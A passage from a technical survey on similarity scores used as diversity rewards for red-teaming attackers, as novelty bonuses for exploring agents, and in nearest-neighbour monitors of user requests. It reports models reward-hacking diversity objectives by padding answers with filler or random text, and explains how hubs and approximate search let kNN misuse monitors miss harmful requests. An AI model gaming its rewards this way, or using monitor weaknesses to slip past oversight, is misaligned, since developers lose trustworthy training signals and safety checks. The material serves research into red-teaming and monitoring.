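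The other methods do less well under a stricter definition of success. The attackers trained with specific goals were supposed to elicit a particular unsafe response, but mostly elicited other responses that the moderation classifier would flag. The single-attack method met the assigned goal in 15% of attacks, and the two series methods did so in 3%. The responses therefore lacked much of the variety in the goals.

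### Removing the goal before comparing style

Two attacks can use the same template, such as a satirical article, for different harmful goals. Beutel and colleagues wanted their reward to treat such attacks as repeats, so they divided each embedding into a part that reflects the goal and a part that reflects style, and compared only the style parts.

The calculation starts with the embeddings of all the goals in a training batch. Together these span a set of directions, the goal subspace. If the columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that cover this subspace, then P = QQᵀ projects any embedding onto it. Subtracting the projection leaves the style part:

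style(x) = x − xP

Suppose the first two coordinates of an embedding represent goals and the last two represent tactics. Attacks A = (3, 0, 1, 0) and B = (3, 0, 0, 1) share a goal but use different tactics. Attack C = (0, 3, 1, 0) has a different goal but uses A's tactic. On the full embeddings, A has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to B and only 0.1 to C. After the projection removes the first two coordinates, A's similarity to B is 0 and its similarity to C is 1. A reward based on the full embeddings would therefore favor keeping the same tactic and changing the goal, while the style reward favors changing the tactic.

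Real embeddings don't separate style from goals so neatly. The projection also removes any style information that lies in the goal directions, and if a batch's goals covered every dimension, nothing would remain. Still, the reward worked as intended in the table, raising style diversity from 0.38 to 0.48. In a separate test on hidden instructions in web pages and other outside text, style diversity was 0.62 with the projection and 0.50 without it. Each version did best on the measure it was trained on, so we can't tell from these figures which attacks a person would find more varied.

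More recent measurements support the reason for the projection. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on 50 goals using two embedding models and two lists of tactics. With one combination of model and list, attacks that shared both goal and tactic had an average cosine similarity of 0.72. Changing only the tactic lowered it to 0.65, and changing only the goal lowered it to 0.35. Across all four combinations, changing the goal lowered the similarity by 0.28 to 0.37, and changing the tactic lowered it by only 0.07 to 0.13. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) likewise warns that attacks with varied embeddings do not necessarily vary in style or kind of risk.

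### Why a true distance can be gamed too

Filler text can also inflate a diversity reward that uses a true distance. Suppose an attacker sends the same attack twice, each time adding different filler. If the attack and each filler contain 20 distinct n-grams, the two texts share 20 of 60 distinct n-grams (ignoring those that span the join), so their Jaccard distance is 0.67. Jaccard distance is a true distance, but a reward based on it would score the second text as mostly new.

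Embeddings give a similar result. If the first coordinate represents the attack and the other two represent different filler, the texts might be at (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. Containment would do better if the first attack had no filler, because the padded copy would still contain all of its n-grams. An attacker that padded both texts would defeat containment too.

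A score can satisfy the metric axioms and still count differences in wording, length or filler, so an optimiser can raise its diversity reward by varying these if that is easier than inventing a new tactic. Because training optimises the reward, errors in it do more harm than similar errors in deduplication. If a score overrates the difference between one pair of documents in 1,000, a deduplication program keeps a few extra copies. When the same error earns an attacker a higher reward, training makes the attacks that exploit it more common, so an error that was rare at first can affect most of the output.

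Others have seen this behaviour since 2024. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) reports that attackers tend to "reward-hack" diversity objectives, earning the reward without doing what its designers wanted. Chen and colleagues saw it outside red-teaming, even with their determinant. On reasoning problems, their model learned to give a correct answer and then add random text, which raised its diversity score. The model also exploited a relevance check based on cosine similarity.

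A common safeguard is to reward diversity only when the main task succeeds. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) does this for correct solutions and also caps the diversity reward. Song and colleagues give diversity credit only to attacks above a threshold of effectiveness. This stops a model from earning credit for varied failures, but the model can still earn it by adding filler to a correct answer, because that answer still passes the check. The cap limits how much the model can gain from filler, but adding filler remains the easiest way to earn the reward.

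### Using a judge to recognise tactics

Another approach is to reward the attacker for using neglected tactics. In Song and colleagues' method, a language model judge lists the tactics in each turn of a conversation, and an attack gets a higher reward if its tactics are rare in its group. Adding filler shouldn't change the list, as long as the judge ignores it.

Labels can be too coarse, however, because an attacker could use several named tactics while giving each the same persona, opening and output format. Song and colleagues therefore remove the goal from the embeddings, using a method that leaves no linear trace of it, and then add rewards based on nearest neighbours. Measured with a separate, more detailed list of tactics, their attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful tactics as the strongest competing method. This count is better evidence than a score that also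 served as the reward, though it still depends on automatic labels.

An attacker can also learn to fool a judge. Tava cites a study of AI agents in which rewards from a judge were easier to game than a reward based on embeddings. Tava's own figures on tactics come from matching each attack to the nearest of seven short descriptions in embedding space, so they don't provide an independent check on the embedding distances.

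### Sorting the faults by cause

Replacing cosine similarity with the angle helps to separate the causes of the faults in this section, because the angle is a true distance and ranks pairs in the same order. The table shows this test applied to each fault.

| Fault | Most likely cause | Does using the angle remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an unusual attack costs almost nothing | A bad average | No |
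| Two clusters outscore ten different answers | A bad average | No |
| Filler text raises the reward | A score blind to what matters, under pressure from an optimiser | No |
| A change of goal counts for more than a change of tactic | A score blind to what matters | No |
| Attacks with varied scores look uniform to readers | Probably a score blind to what matters | Not tested |
| Attackers trained only for success converge on a few attacks | Pressure from an optimiser | Not applicable, since the reward contains no similarity score |

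The two averaging faults have to be checked by calculation, because changing the scale can change which average is larger. In the example with 1,000 past prompts, the eleventh copy still scores higher than the new prompt, with an average angle from the history of 89 degrees compared with 79. Straight-line distance, which is also a true distance, gives 1.40 for the copy and 1.27 for the new prompt. In the example with ten answers, the two clusters still score higher, with an average angle of 100 degrees compared with 90 for the ten different answers.

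Straight-line distance corrects the last example, giving the clusters a score of 1.11 and the different answers 1.41. But the angle satisfies the same axioms and fails to correct it, so the axioms don't explain the correction. Opposite embeddings are twice as far apart as perpendicular ones by angle or cosine distance, but only 1.41 times as far by straight-line distance. The clusters' few extreme distances therefore raise their score less.

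None of these faults depends on the triangle inequality, because the rewards use direct comparisons between attacks rather than distances inferred through a third attack. The cause of the uniform-looking attacks is the least certain, since the ten-batch memory or the average could also have produced them. To identify the cause, people would have to label the tactics without seeing the scores, and neither Tava nor Beutel and colleagues collected such labels.

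## Novelty bonuses for exploring agents

Novelty bonuses for exploring agents, like diversity rewards in red-teaming, make a similarity score part of the training objective. An exploring agent may be able to exploit its bonus just by looking at something that never stops changing, whereas an attacking model has to write filler to exploit its reward.

### Novelty search

These bonuses go back to novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley (2008) introduced in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*. It changes how evolutionary algorithms choose which candidates in a population to copy and mutate. Choosing them by their progress towards a goal can backfire. If a robot in a maze scores points for stopping close to the exit, robots that enter a dead end beside the exit score well and fill the population. Novelty search instead selects robots that behave unlike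 earlier ones, regardless of how close they get to the exit.

Let x describe a candidate's behaviour, such as where a maze robot stops, and let μ₁ to μₖ be its k closest matches in the current population and an archive of past behaviours. The novelty of x, in the formula that *NOVELEAT* gives, is the average distance to those matches:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

A robot that stops 2, 3 and 4 metres from its three nearest predecessors has a novelty of 3, the average of those distances. Once three robots have stopped at exactly the same spot, the next one to stop there scores 0, however large the archive is. Lehman and Stanley's *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) reports that novelty search significantly outperformed goal-directed search at solving mazes and at making a simulated two-legged robot walk.

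What counts as new depends on how the designer describes behaviour. If the description is the robot's final position, only ending up somewhere else counts. If it is the robot's camera image, a change caused by a flickering lamp also counts.

### Memory within an episode

Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, used nearest neighbours in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Their agent starts each episode, such as one play of a video game, with an empty memory, and stores an embedding of every observation. The bonus for a new observation with embedding f is

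r = 1 / (√(Σ K(f, fᵢ)) + c)

where the sum runs over the k nearest stored embeddings and c is 0.001. K is a similarity score based on straight-line distance d:

K(f, fᵢ) = ε / (d²/dₘ² + ε)

Here ε is 0.001 and dₘ² is a running average of the squared distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. K is 1 for an exact match and about 0.001 at the typical distance, so the sum roughly counts how many times the agent has been in this situation.

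If k is 10 and all ten neighbours are at the typical distance, the bonus is about 9.9. If one of them is an exact match, the bonus drops to 1.0, whereas the plain average distance would drop by only a tenth. One minus K breaks the triangle inequality at short distances, but this does no harm because the bonus uses only direct comparisons.

Badia and colleagues wanted the embeddings to leave out things that the agent can't influence, such as pedestrians in a busy street. They trained the embedding network to predict the agent's action from the observations immediately before and after it. Information about pedestrians doesn't help with that prediction, so the training does little to make the network encode it.

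One experiment compared two versions of the agent in a maze whose walls changed colour at random at every step. Both used the same true distance, but one used trained embeddings and the other used an untrained network. With the trained embeddings, the agent explored each branch of the maze before turning back. With the untrained network, it learned only to avoid touching the walls, which ends the episode. It could keep collecting bonuses by stepping back and forth between two squares, because the changing colours made every observation look new.

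Even the trained embeddings may still reflect some irrelevant changes. The full agent averaged 8,400 points on the Atari game *Pitfall!*, where no earlier agent had scored above zero without demonstrations or hand-made features. A simpler version's average rose from 9,400 to 15,200 when Badia and colleagues removed a second bonus for observations that were unfamiliar across episodes, though the three runs varied widely. They suggest the on-screen timer as one explanation, since it makes the same room look different from moment to moment.

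### Why random noise stays new

Suppose an agent sees colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers, and a screen fills its view with static. If each number is random with a variance of 1, the distance between two images is about √(2 × 12,288), or 157. The distance varies so little that even the closest of a million stored images would be more than 150 away. If a real step through a maze changes 200 of the numbers by 1 each, the distance is only √200, or about 14. The static therefore looks more novel than walking does, and it never becomes familiar. *Never Give Up* divides by the typical distance, but this doesn't help, because each new image of static is at about the typical distance from the others, so the agent keeps getting a bonus of about 9.9.

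Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes a literal version, in which agents rewarded for observations they failed to predict could change the channel on a television in a maze. The television drastically slowed their learning, although some eventually reached the goal reliably. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) describes a similar maze in which the agent could watch static at any time. Only one of the exploration methods tested there beat an agent with no bonus, by 0.9 to 0.85.

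Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, tested a nearest-neighbour bonus called APT on three grid-world tasks, with five runs of each. In one task, the agent had to find a key hidden in a box and move a ball that blocked a door. APT completed this task about twice as often as the researchers' own method. They then added random noise that depended on the agent's actions, and APT's successes fell to nearly zero on all three tasks. In a button-pressing puzzle, however, the noise only moderately reduced the number of configurations that APT reached.

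Embeddings trained to predict actions don't solve this version of the problem, because the noise depends on what the agent does. The performance of two other methods that use such embeddings, ICM and E3B, also dropped to nearly zero on the grid-world tasks.

Straight-line distance satisfies all the metric axioms, so a violated axiom can't explain why static looks new. A threshold wouldn't fix the problem. In the 64-by-64 example, a minimum distance high enough to exclude the static would also exclude every real step, and a cap on the bonus would still reward the agent for watching static forever.

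The bonus measures what its designers intended. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) explains that distance to the nearest neighbours is a way to estimate entropy, or how widely the agent's observations are spread. Static has very high entropy, so an agent that maximises entropy would be expected to watch it. Joseph and colleagues found that entropy was a poor guide even without noise. APT and E3B visited the most varied situations across the tasks, but only APT gained a clear advantage from this, and only in the task with the hidden key.

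### Distances that depend on direction

A novelty bonus can ignore static if it counts the steps an agent needs to get from one situation to another instead of comparing images. Two views of the same spot then count as close, even if the static in them differs completely.

However, the number of steps can depend on the direction. If a one-way door leads from room A to room B, and there is no other way back, then B is one step from A but A can't be reached from B. Any symmetric distance must therefore be wrong in at least one direction.

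A quasimetric drops only the symmetry requirement and keeps the other metric axioms, including the triangle inequality.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, trained agents with a quasimetric of this kind. Let H be the number of steps the agent takes to reach y from x when it follows its current habits, and let γ be a number slightly below 1, such as 0.99. The distance is

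d(x, y) = −log E[γᴴ]

where E is the average over the agent's possible routes. If the agent always goes straight through the one-way door, H is 1 and the distance from A to B is 0.01. From B to A, H is infinite, so γᴴ is 0 and the distance is infinite.

The distance also depends on how likely the agent is to take a step. If it goes through the door only one time in ten and otherwise stays where it is, the distance from A to B is about 0.096, nearly ten times as long as before. A bonus based on this distance is larger for actions the agent rarely takes and shrinks as they become habits.

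The triangle inequality holds because going through y is one way to get from x to z. The average of γᴴ for the whole trip is therefore at least the product of the averages for its two parts. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum and reverses the inequality, which gives d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). Yearsley and colleagues used the same product rule for human judgements of similarity.

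The agent can't calculate these averages directly, so Jiang and colleagues trained a network to estimate the distance. The network learns from real pairs, in which the second situation came a random number of steps after the first, and from mismatched pairs. It gives each pair the score c(y) − d(x, y), where d(x, y) is the estimated distance from x to y and c(y) accounts for how common y is. Training raises the scores of real pairs above those of mismatched ones. After training, the program uses only d. The bonus is the smallest distance from any earlier situation in the episode to the current one.

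### What temporal distance gained

In a spiral maze, the learned distance closely followed the true number of steps between positions, but two other similarity scores did not. Straight-line distance between action-predicting embeddings was uneven, and an estimate of whether two positions were within a few steps of each other couldn't distinguish most of the more distant positions.

Jiang and colleagues then compared their method with seven other exploration methods on eight difficult grid-world tasks. On the hardest, their agent came close to the best possible performance within 20 million steps, half as many as the strongest competitor, NovelD, needed. NovelD relies on counting visits, and it failed completely when the researchers added random noise to every observation, because no observation occurred twice. Two methods based on other similarity scores still worked reasonably well with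 the noise, but temporal distance did better than both.

Asymmetry doesn't explain these gains. The agent performed almost identically when the researchers removed the asymmetric part of the network, probably because most moves in these tasks are reversible. The researchers also acknowledge that their method assumes the agent can always get back, since the distance is otherwise infinite. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about irreversible moves, where a quasimetric should matter most.

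The direction in which the bonus measures distance also matters for safety. The bonus measures how hard it was to reach the current situation, and B is easy to reach from A. A developer who wanted to discourage irreversible steps would need the distance from B back to A.

Another comparison tested different formulas for the network's score in a maze with randomly coloured walls. Cosine similarity was poor at telling distant positions apart, while straight-line distance and the quasimetric without c(y) gave similar results. Adding c(y) to the quasimetric gave the best result. Cosine's failure may have a simpler cause than its violation of the distance axioms. Cosine can't go below −1, so it can't keep changing as the number of steps grows. The angle between two vectors is a true distance, but it has a similar limit because it can't exceed 180 degrees.

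### Rewarding what the agent can learn

Other researchers reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of using distance. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, distinguish uncertainty that more data can reduce from uncertainty that it can't. Their agent has a model that predicts the next observation. The agent's bonus is the logarithm of the model's expected error before its latest update minus the logarithm of its error afterwards. If the error in predicting what lies behind a door falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the bonus is log 5, or about 1.6. The error in predicting TV static stays about the same, so the bonus averages about zero.

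The "expected" error matters because a single measurement can be misleading. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) describes an older method that rewards the drop in error on one observation at a time. In a partly random environment, an agent using this method ended with an average prediction error of 2.94, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random, though the ranges overlapped. Hou and colleagues avoid this weakness by training a second network to predict the earlier error.

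Joseph and colleagues train several prediction models and reward the agent for going where the models disagree. With enough data, all the models predict the same average for static, so the disagreement disappears. Only this method and an older disagreement-based one kept succeeding on all three noisy grid-world tasks.

However, an agent can keep learning things that aren't worth knowing. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware in slightly new ways. It can learn each arrangement, so a bonus for learning gives it no reason to stop. The paper argues that any hand-made formula for novelty or interest is open to this kind of exploitation, because trivial variations can satisfy it. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

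### Asking a language model what is interesting

Zhang and colleagues ask a language model which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent can already do. Their program first weights tasks by how quickly the agent's success rate is changing, then multiplies the weight of every task the model labels boring by 0.001.

They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, using GPT-3 as the judge. They mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting the same material several times, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. If the agent learned all 105 achievable tasks at the same rate, the boring ones would take up 86% of its practice before the judge's correction and 0.6% after it.

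A second test used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, and GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows the number of tasks the agent learned, taking the median of ten runs. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at it at least 20% of the time.

| How the program chose tasks | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
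| By learning progress and the judge | 82 | 14 | 8 |

The agent with the language-model judge learned more tasks, even when the total included the boring ones. Replacing the language model with an oracle the researchers built to identify the interesting tasks made almost no difference.

The main Crafter test was easy for a judge because a rule that ignored numbers could have recognised "collect five wood" as a repeat of "collect wood". Zhang and colleagues also tried boring tasks that combined two interesting ones or reworded one, and the judge still helped. But the list of tasks was fixed, so the agent couldn't invent tasks to get the judge's approval. The tests therefore support using a judge to choose tasks, but they don't establish whether a judge would withstand an optimiser better than a formula does.

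*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) describes a successor to OMNI in which a language model also invents the tasks. The program retrieves the most similar tasks from an archive, then asks a language model whether the new one is interestingly different. Xin's decontamination rule also uses similarity to retrieve candidates and a language model to judge them.

### Rewarding language models for unusual answers

Since 2025, several developers have used novelty bonuses to stop language models from settling on one kind of answer. *ExTra* (2026) describes a program that stores embeddings of a model's earlier answers to each prompt and gives a bonus to new answers unlike them. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes giving each answer a bonus for its distance from the closest other answer in its group. In *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026), a model that rewrites training examples receives a bonus based on how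 much each rewrite adds to the average cosine distance within its group.

All three pay the bonus only for answers that are correct or good enough. *ExTra* also adds it after GRPO has rescaled the rewards, which prevents a problem unrelated to the similarity score. Suppose four answers are all correct and earn bonuses of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02. If the program adds the bonuses before rescaling, the group's standard deviation is only 0.0043, so the last answer gets an advantage of 1.73. A correct answer would get the same advantage if the other three were wrong, so a tiny difference between embeddings, perhaps due to a change in wording, would influence training as much as getting the answer right.

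A language model can earn novelty bonuses by writing random text, without an outside source of noise such as a television. The clearest documented case is the random text that Chen and colleagues found after correct answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* adds penalties for excessive length, switching languages and broken formatting, which would reduce the reward for some ways of gaming the bonus. The penalties show which tricks the developers expected, but not how often models use them.

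Chen and colleagues also measured what happens when the reward for variety becomes too strong. Their reward is the logarithm of a matrix's determinant, and they varied the constant they add to the matrix's diagonal before computing it. With a constant of 1, two answers at right angles score 0.29 more than two identical ones. With 0.1, the difference is 1.75, so the penalty for repetition is about six times as large.

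The table shows the effect on a model trained to follow instructions. Variety is the share of four-word sequences that were distinct across ten answers, and a separate model scored the quality of individual answers.

| Constant | Variety | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 6.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 6.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 3.44 |

Some extra variety did not reduce quality, but the strongest setting cut quality almost in half. A developer who looked only at the variety score would have chosen that setting.

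The results on school mathematics problems were less clear-cut. With a larger weight on diversity, lowering the constant from 1 to 0.1 reduced the accuracy of single answers from 76.7% to 63.5%, but the share of problems with at least one correct answer in ten attempts fell only from 92.7% to 91.3%.

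## Monitoring by nearest neighbours

Red-teaming and exploration use similarity scores to reward a model during training. A nearest-neighbour monitor uses them to judge new items, such as user requests to a finished model. The monitor finds the k stored examples closest to a new item, then applies one of two rules.

One rule is a vote, such as the one among 13 neighbours in kNNGuard. It needs labelled examples of both harmful and harmless items. The other rule uses only distance and needs only examples of normal items. It flags a new item x when

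dₖ(x) > τ

where dₖ(x) is the distance from x to its k-th nearest stored example and τ is a threshold. If the three nearest examples are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 away and k is 3, the score is 0.5, and a threshold of 0.6 lets the item through. With k above 1, a single stray example in the store can't make a strange item look familiar.

The distance rule can flag new kinds of attack that a vote may miss. But unfamiliar items are often harmless, and a harmful request in ordinary wording may lie close to normal ones.

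### How well distance detects unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often test distance-based detectors on photographs. The detector uses embeddings of a classifier's training images to recognise images from outside the classifier's categories. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, tested a detector called VarRatio, which compares a new image with the average embedding of each category instead of with individual stored images. Its score rises with the distance to the nearest average and falls when the distances to the averages vary more. VarRatio reached an average AUROC of 89.13% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 50%. Results depend on the images, and Lee and Kang cite earlier benchmarks in which no detector performed best on every combination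 of familiar and unfamiliar sets.

Improvements on this problem tend to be small. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a modified store of embeddings that beat the next-best method on ImageNet by 2.59% in false-positive rate and 0.88% in AUROC. The false-positive rate is the share of one group that a detector misclassifies when its threshold is set to classify 95% of the other group correctly.

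Larger reported gains can be misleading when developers tune a detector on examples of what it should catch. The usual check is to tune on half of a set of unfamiliar images and test on the other half. Lee and Kang compared this with tuning on several sets and testing on a different one. The table shows AUROC for VarRatio, which needs no such tuning, and for two tuned detectors. The scores are averaged over 11 networks for ImageNet and six network designs for CIFAR-100, a collection of small images.

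| Detector | ImageNet, same source | ImageNet, new source | CIFAR-100, same source | CIFAR-100, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarRatio, no tuning | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| Tuned on 13 summary numbers | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| Tuned on the whole embedding | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |

On CIFAR-100, the detector that scored best on the usual check did worst on a new source, because it had mostly learned to recognise the set it was tuned on. A monitor tuned on a collection of known attacks could fail on new ones in the same way. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation set did not cause this problem, so developers can probably set one threshold this way without misleading themselves.

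There is less evidence about monitors for anomalous model behaviour. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a method that slightly alters a model's parameters many times and records how its output for each input changes. On a standard benchmark of unfamiliar images, a version that can run while the model is in use was competitive with the best existing detectors but did not beat them. An offline version, which uses nearest-neighbour distance after compressing the data, reached an AUROC of 100% on one task.

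### Counting hubs and antihubs

A hub is an item that is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many other items, and an antihub is an item that is among the nearest neighbours of none. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) showed that high-dimensional data tends to produce both.

We can find them by listing the k nearest neighbours of every item, then counting how many lists each item appears in. We call this count Nₖ. With n items, the lists have k × n places in total, so the average count is exactly k. If some items appear in far more than k lists, others must appear in fewer than k.

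Skewness measures how lopsided the counts are:

S = E[(Nₖ − μ)³] / σ³

where E is the average over all items, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the counts. A symmetrical spread scores 0. Suppose ten items each name their single nearest neighbour. One item is named six times, four are named once and five are never named. The mean is 1, the standard deviation is 1.73 and the skewness is 2.3.

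Radovanović and colleagues generated 10,000 random points and listed each one's five nearest neighbours by straight-line distance. They drew the coordinates either evenly between 0 and 1 or from a bell curve. They then counted how often each point appeared in the other points' lists. The table shows the skewness of these counts.

| Dimensions | Evenly spread coordinates | Bell-curve coordinates |
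|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.54 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 5.45 | 19.21 |

Straight-line distance satisfies every metric axiom, so broken axioms can't explain these hubs. The main exception was cosine distance, which breaks the axioms but produced no marked hubs with normally distributed data, even in 100 dimensions.

### Why central points become hubs

Hubs form near the centre of the data. For points with independent bell-curve coordinates of variance 1, the average squared distance from a point x to the others is

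|x|² + d

where |x| is the distance of x from the centre and d is the number of dimensions. In 100 dimensions, a typical point is about 10 units from the centre and, on average, 14.1 from other points. A point only 8.6 units from the centre averages 13.1. That advantage of 1 unit is large, because the distances from any one point to the others have a standard deviation of only about 0.9. The central point therefore gets into many lists. Radovanović and colleagues proved that, beyond some number of dimensions, this advantage keeps growing as dimensions are added.

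Cosine ignores how far a point is from the origin. When the data is centred on the origin and spread evenly in all directions, no point is more central than another by angle, which explains the exception. Real embeddings are rarely spread so evenly. Where cosine does produce hubs, switching to the angle removes none of them, because the two measures rank neighbours identically.

Across 50 real data sets, skewness had a correlation of 0.62 with the number of dimensions and 0.80 with an estimate of the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly how many numbers are needed to describe the data without losing much. Removing dimensions is therefore an unreliable way to reduce skewness. In most of the team's tests, it had little effect until so few dimensions remained that useful information could be lost.

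### What hubs would do to a monitor

Suppose a monitor flags a request when at least seven of its 13 nearest neighbours are harmful examples. If five harmless hubs appear in almost every list of neighbours, harmful examples must fill seven of the remaining eight places to trigger an alarm, so the monitor may miss harmful requests. If the five hubs are harmful examples instead, a harmless request triggers a false alarm when just two of its other eight neighbours are harmful.

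The monitor loses the benefit of an example that is an antihub. A developer might discover a new attack and add it to the store, but if later variants of the attack all have 13 closer neighbours, the monitor behaves as if nobody had added it. An exact search would still find the example for a word-for-word copy, because the distance between them is zero.

These consequences follow from the voting rule, and experiments on ordinary classifiers that use the same rule support them. Radovanović and colleagues counted how often each item appeared in the neighbour list of an item with a different label. They then reduced the votes of the items with the highest counts, multiplying each vote by e⁻ʰ, where h is the number of standard deviations by which the item's count exceeded the average. An item two standard deviations above average kept 14% of its vote. This improved accuracy on the six data sets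 they show, several of which contain images of handwritten digits.

Hubs mostly concentrate errors instead of creating them. Across the 50 data sets, the overall share of neighbours with the wrong label had almost no correlation with skewness (−0.08), but a strong one with how often items with different labels fell into the same cluster (0.85). If an embedding doesn't separate harmful requests from harmless ones, a monitor will make mistakes with or without hubs. With hubs, though, a few stored examples can account for many of the mistakes.

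The distance rule has a related weakness. Radovanović and colleagues computed outlier scores for evenly spread random data, which has no true outliers. The gap between the highest and lowest scores widened as they added dimensions, and most of the high-scoring points were antihubs. A monitor could therefore flag a normal request only because it lies far from the centre of the data.

A monitor could also count every stored example within a fixed distance. Radovanović and colleagues state that hubs do not occur under this rule, but a central item still has an advantage. In the 100-dimensional example, the central point is within 12 units of about 9% of the other points, compared with fewer than 1% for a typical point. A fixed distance also lets the monitor refer a request to a person when no stored example is close enough, instead of forcing a vote.

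### Hubs in modern embeddings

Most evidence of hubs in modern embeddings comes from search systems, and none of the counts below comes from a monitor for misuse. A search system often compares different kinds of items, such as captions and images, whereas a prompt monitor compares prompts with prompts and may store far fewer items. These counts show that current models can produce hubs, but not how many a particular monitor has.

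*MINER* (2026) examined an image search with 3,248 images and 8,231 text queries, using SigLIP 2, a model that embeds both images and text. The most common image appeared in 212 of the queries' top-ten lists, compared with about 25 if every image had appeared equally often, and 1.6% of the images appeared in none. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) tested another image search with 5,000 images and 25,000 captions. One image was the top answer to 102 captions, where an equal share would have been five.

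Hubs also appear when a model compares text with text. In *Are we describing the same sound?*, Peter, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) embedded 150 terms that listeners had used to describe piano performances, then listed each term's eight nearest neighbours. The skewness was 1.12 for OpenAI's ada-002 model and 1.97 for BGE, compared with 0.37 for a random baseline.

### When all distances look alike

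Distances between points also become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, measured this with sets of 500 random points in up to 10,000 dimensions, drawn from seven kinds of distribution. Once the points were centred and rescaled, the spread of cosine similarities between them shrank in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of dimensions. The standard deviation is about 0.036 at 768 dimensions, a common size for text embeddings, and about 0.018 at 3,072.

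Straight-line distances behave in much the same way. Their standard deviation, as a share of the average distance, is approximately

σ / (2μ√m)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the squared difference in one coordinate. For bell-curve data, this comes to about 2.6% at 768 dimensions. From about 100 dimensions, all seven distributions gave nearly the same cosine results.

Small gaps make a ranking fragile, though they don't change it by themselves. When Lopez Fune slightly altered the embeddings, neighbour lists changed more in higher dimensions, and so did the top-ranked item. Hubs also became more pronounced. In a monitor, a harmless change of wording could replace some of the neighbours that vote. Giving closer neighbours a larger vote would also make little difference if all 13 neighbours were almost equally far away.

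Random points probably exaggerate the problem, because real data has structure. Radovanović and colleagues tested this by shuffling the values within each column of their data sets, which keeps the values but destroys the relationships between columns. In one set of handwritten digits with 216 measurements each, shuffling raised skewness from 0.83 to 5.49. Skewness also rose in most of the other high-dimensional sets. Lopez Fune acknowledges that real embeddings may weaken or strengthen the effects. A developer therefore has to measure them on the monitor's own data rather than infer them from the number of dimensions.

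### Searches that miss the nearest neighbour

A monitor with a very large store may use an approximate index to save time. HNSW, a popular design, links each stored item to some of those near it. A search starts at one item, moves to whichever linked item is closest to the query, and repeats. In the simplest version, it stops when no linked item is closer than the current one. This greedy search can stop before it reaches the stored item closest to the query.

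Indexes that prune by the triangle inequality skip a group of points only when the inequality guarantees that the group contains no answer. A greedy search lacks this guarantee, so it can miss the true nearest neighbour even when the score is a true distance.

*HypRAG* (2026) reports how often this happens in a collection of 100,000 web passages with 6,980 queries. For an embedding model built on ordinary geometry, the HNSW search found 91.3% of the single nearest passages, 89.1% of the ten nearest and 70.7% of the 100 nearest. A model built on curved, hyperbolic geometry did slightly better, with 91.7%, 90.6% and 75.0%. A monitor with the same error rate would miss the closest stored example for about one request in eleven. It might still find other examples with the same label, so the verdict wouldn't always change.

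Hubs can make these misses worse. In *NN-Descent on High-Dimensional Data*, Bratić, Houle and colleagues (2018) found that a fast method for building neighbour graphs worked well only when the intrinsic dimension was low, and they linked the failures to hubs. If a graph links each item only to its nearest neighbours, no link leads to an antihub, so a greedy search can find it only by starting there. Index designers add other links to reduce this problem.

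Many monitors don't need an approximate index. A store of 100 prompts takes almost no time to search completely. Even with 100,000 examples of 768 numbers each, comparing a request with all of them takes about 77 million multiplications, which a modern processor can do in a fraction of a second.

### Correcting for hubs

A hub is close to almost everything, so its closeness to a particular request means little. Most corrections compare two items' similarity with what is usual for each of them. *scikit-hubness* (Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer, 2019) lists local scaling and mutual proximity, which both rescale distances this way, among the most successful methods.

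A related method, CSLS, uses a bank of sample queries. For a query q and a stored item g, the corrected score is

2 · sim(q, g) − r(q) − r(g)

where r(q) is the query's average similarity to its closest stored items, and r(g) is the stored item's average similarity to its closest queries in the bank. Suppose a hub has a similarity of 0.80 to a request and an r of 0.78, while a more specific example has a similarity of 0.76 and an r of 0.60. Leaving out r(q), which is the same for both, the hub scores 0.82 and the specific example 0.92. The correction reverses their order.

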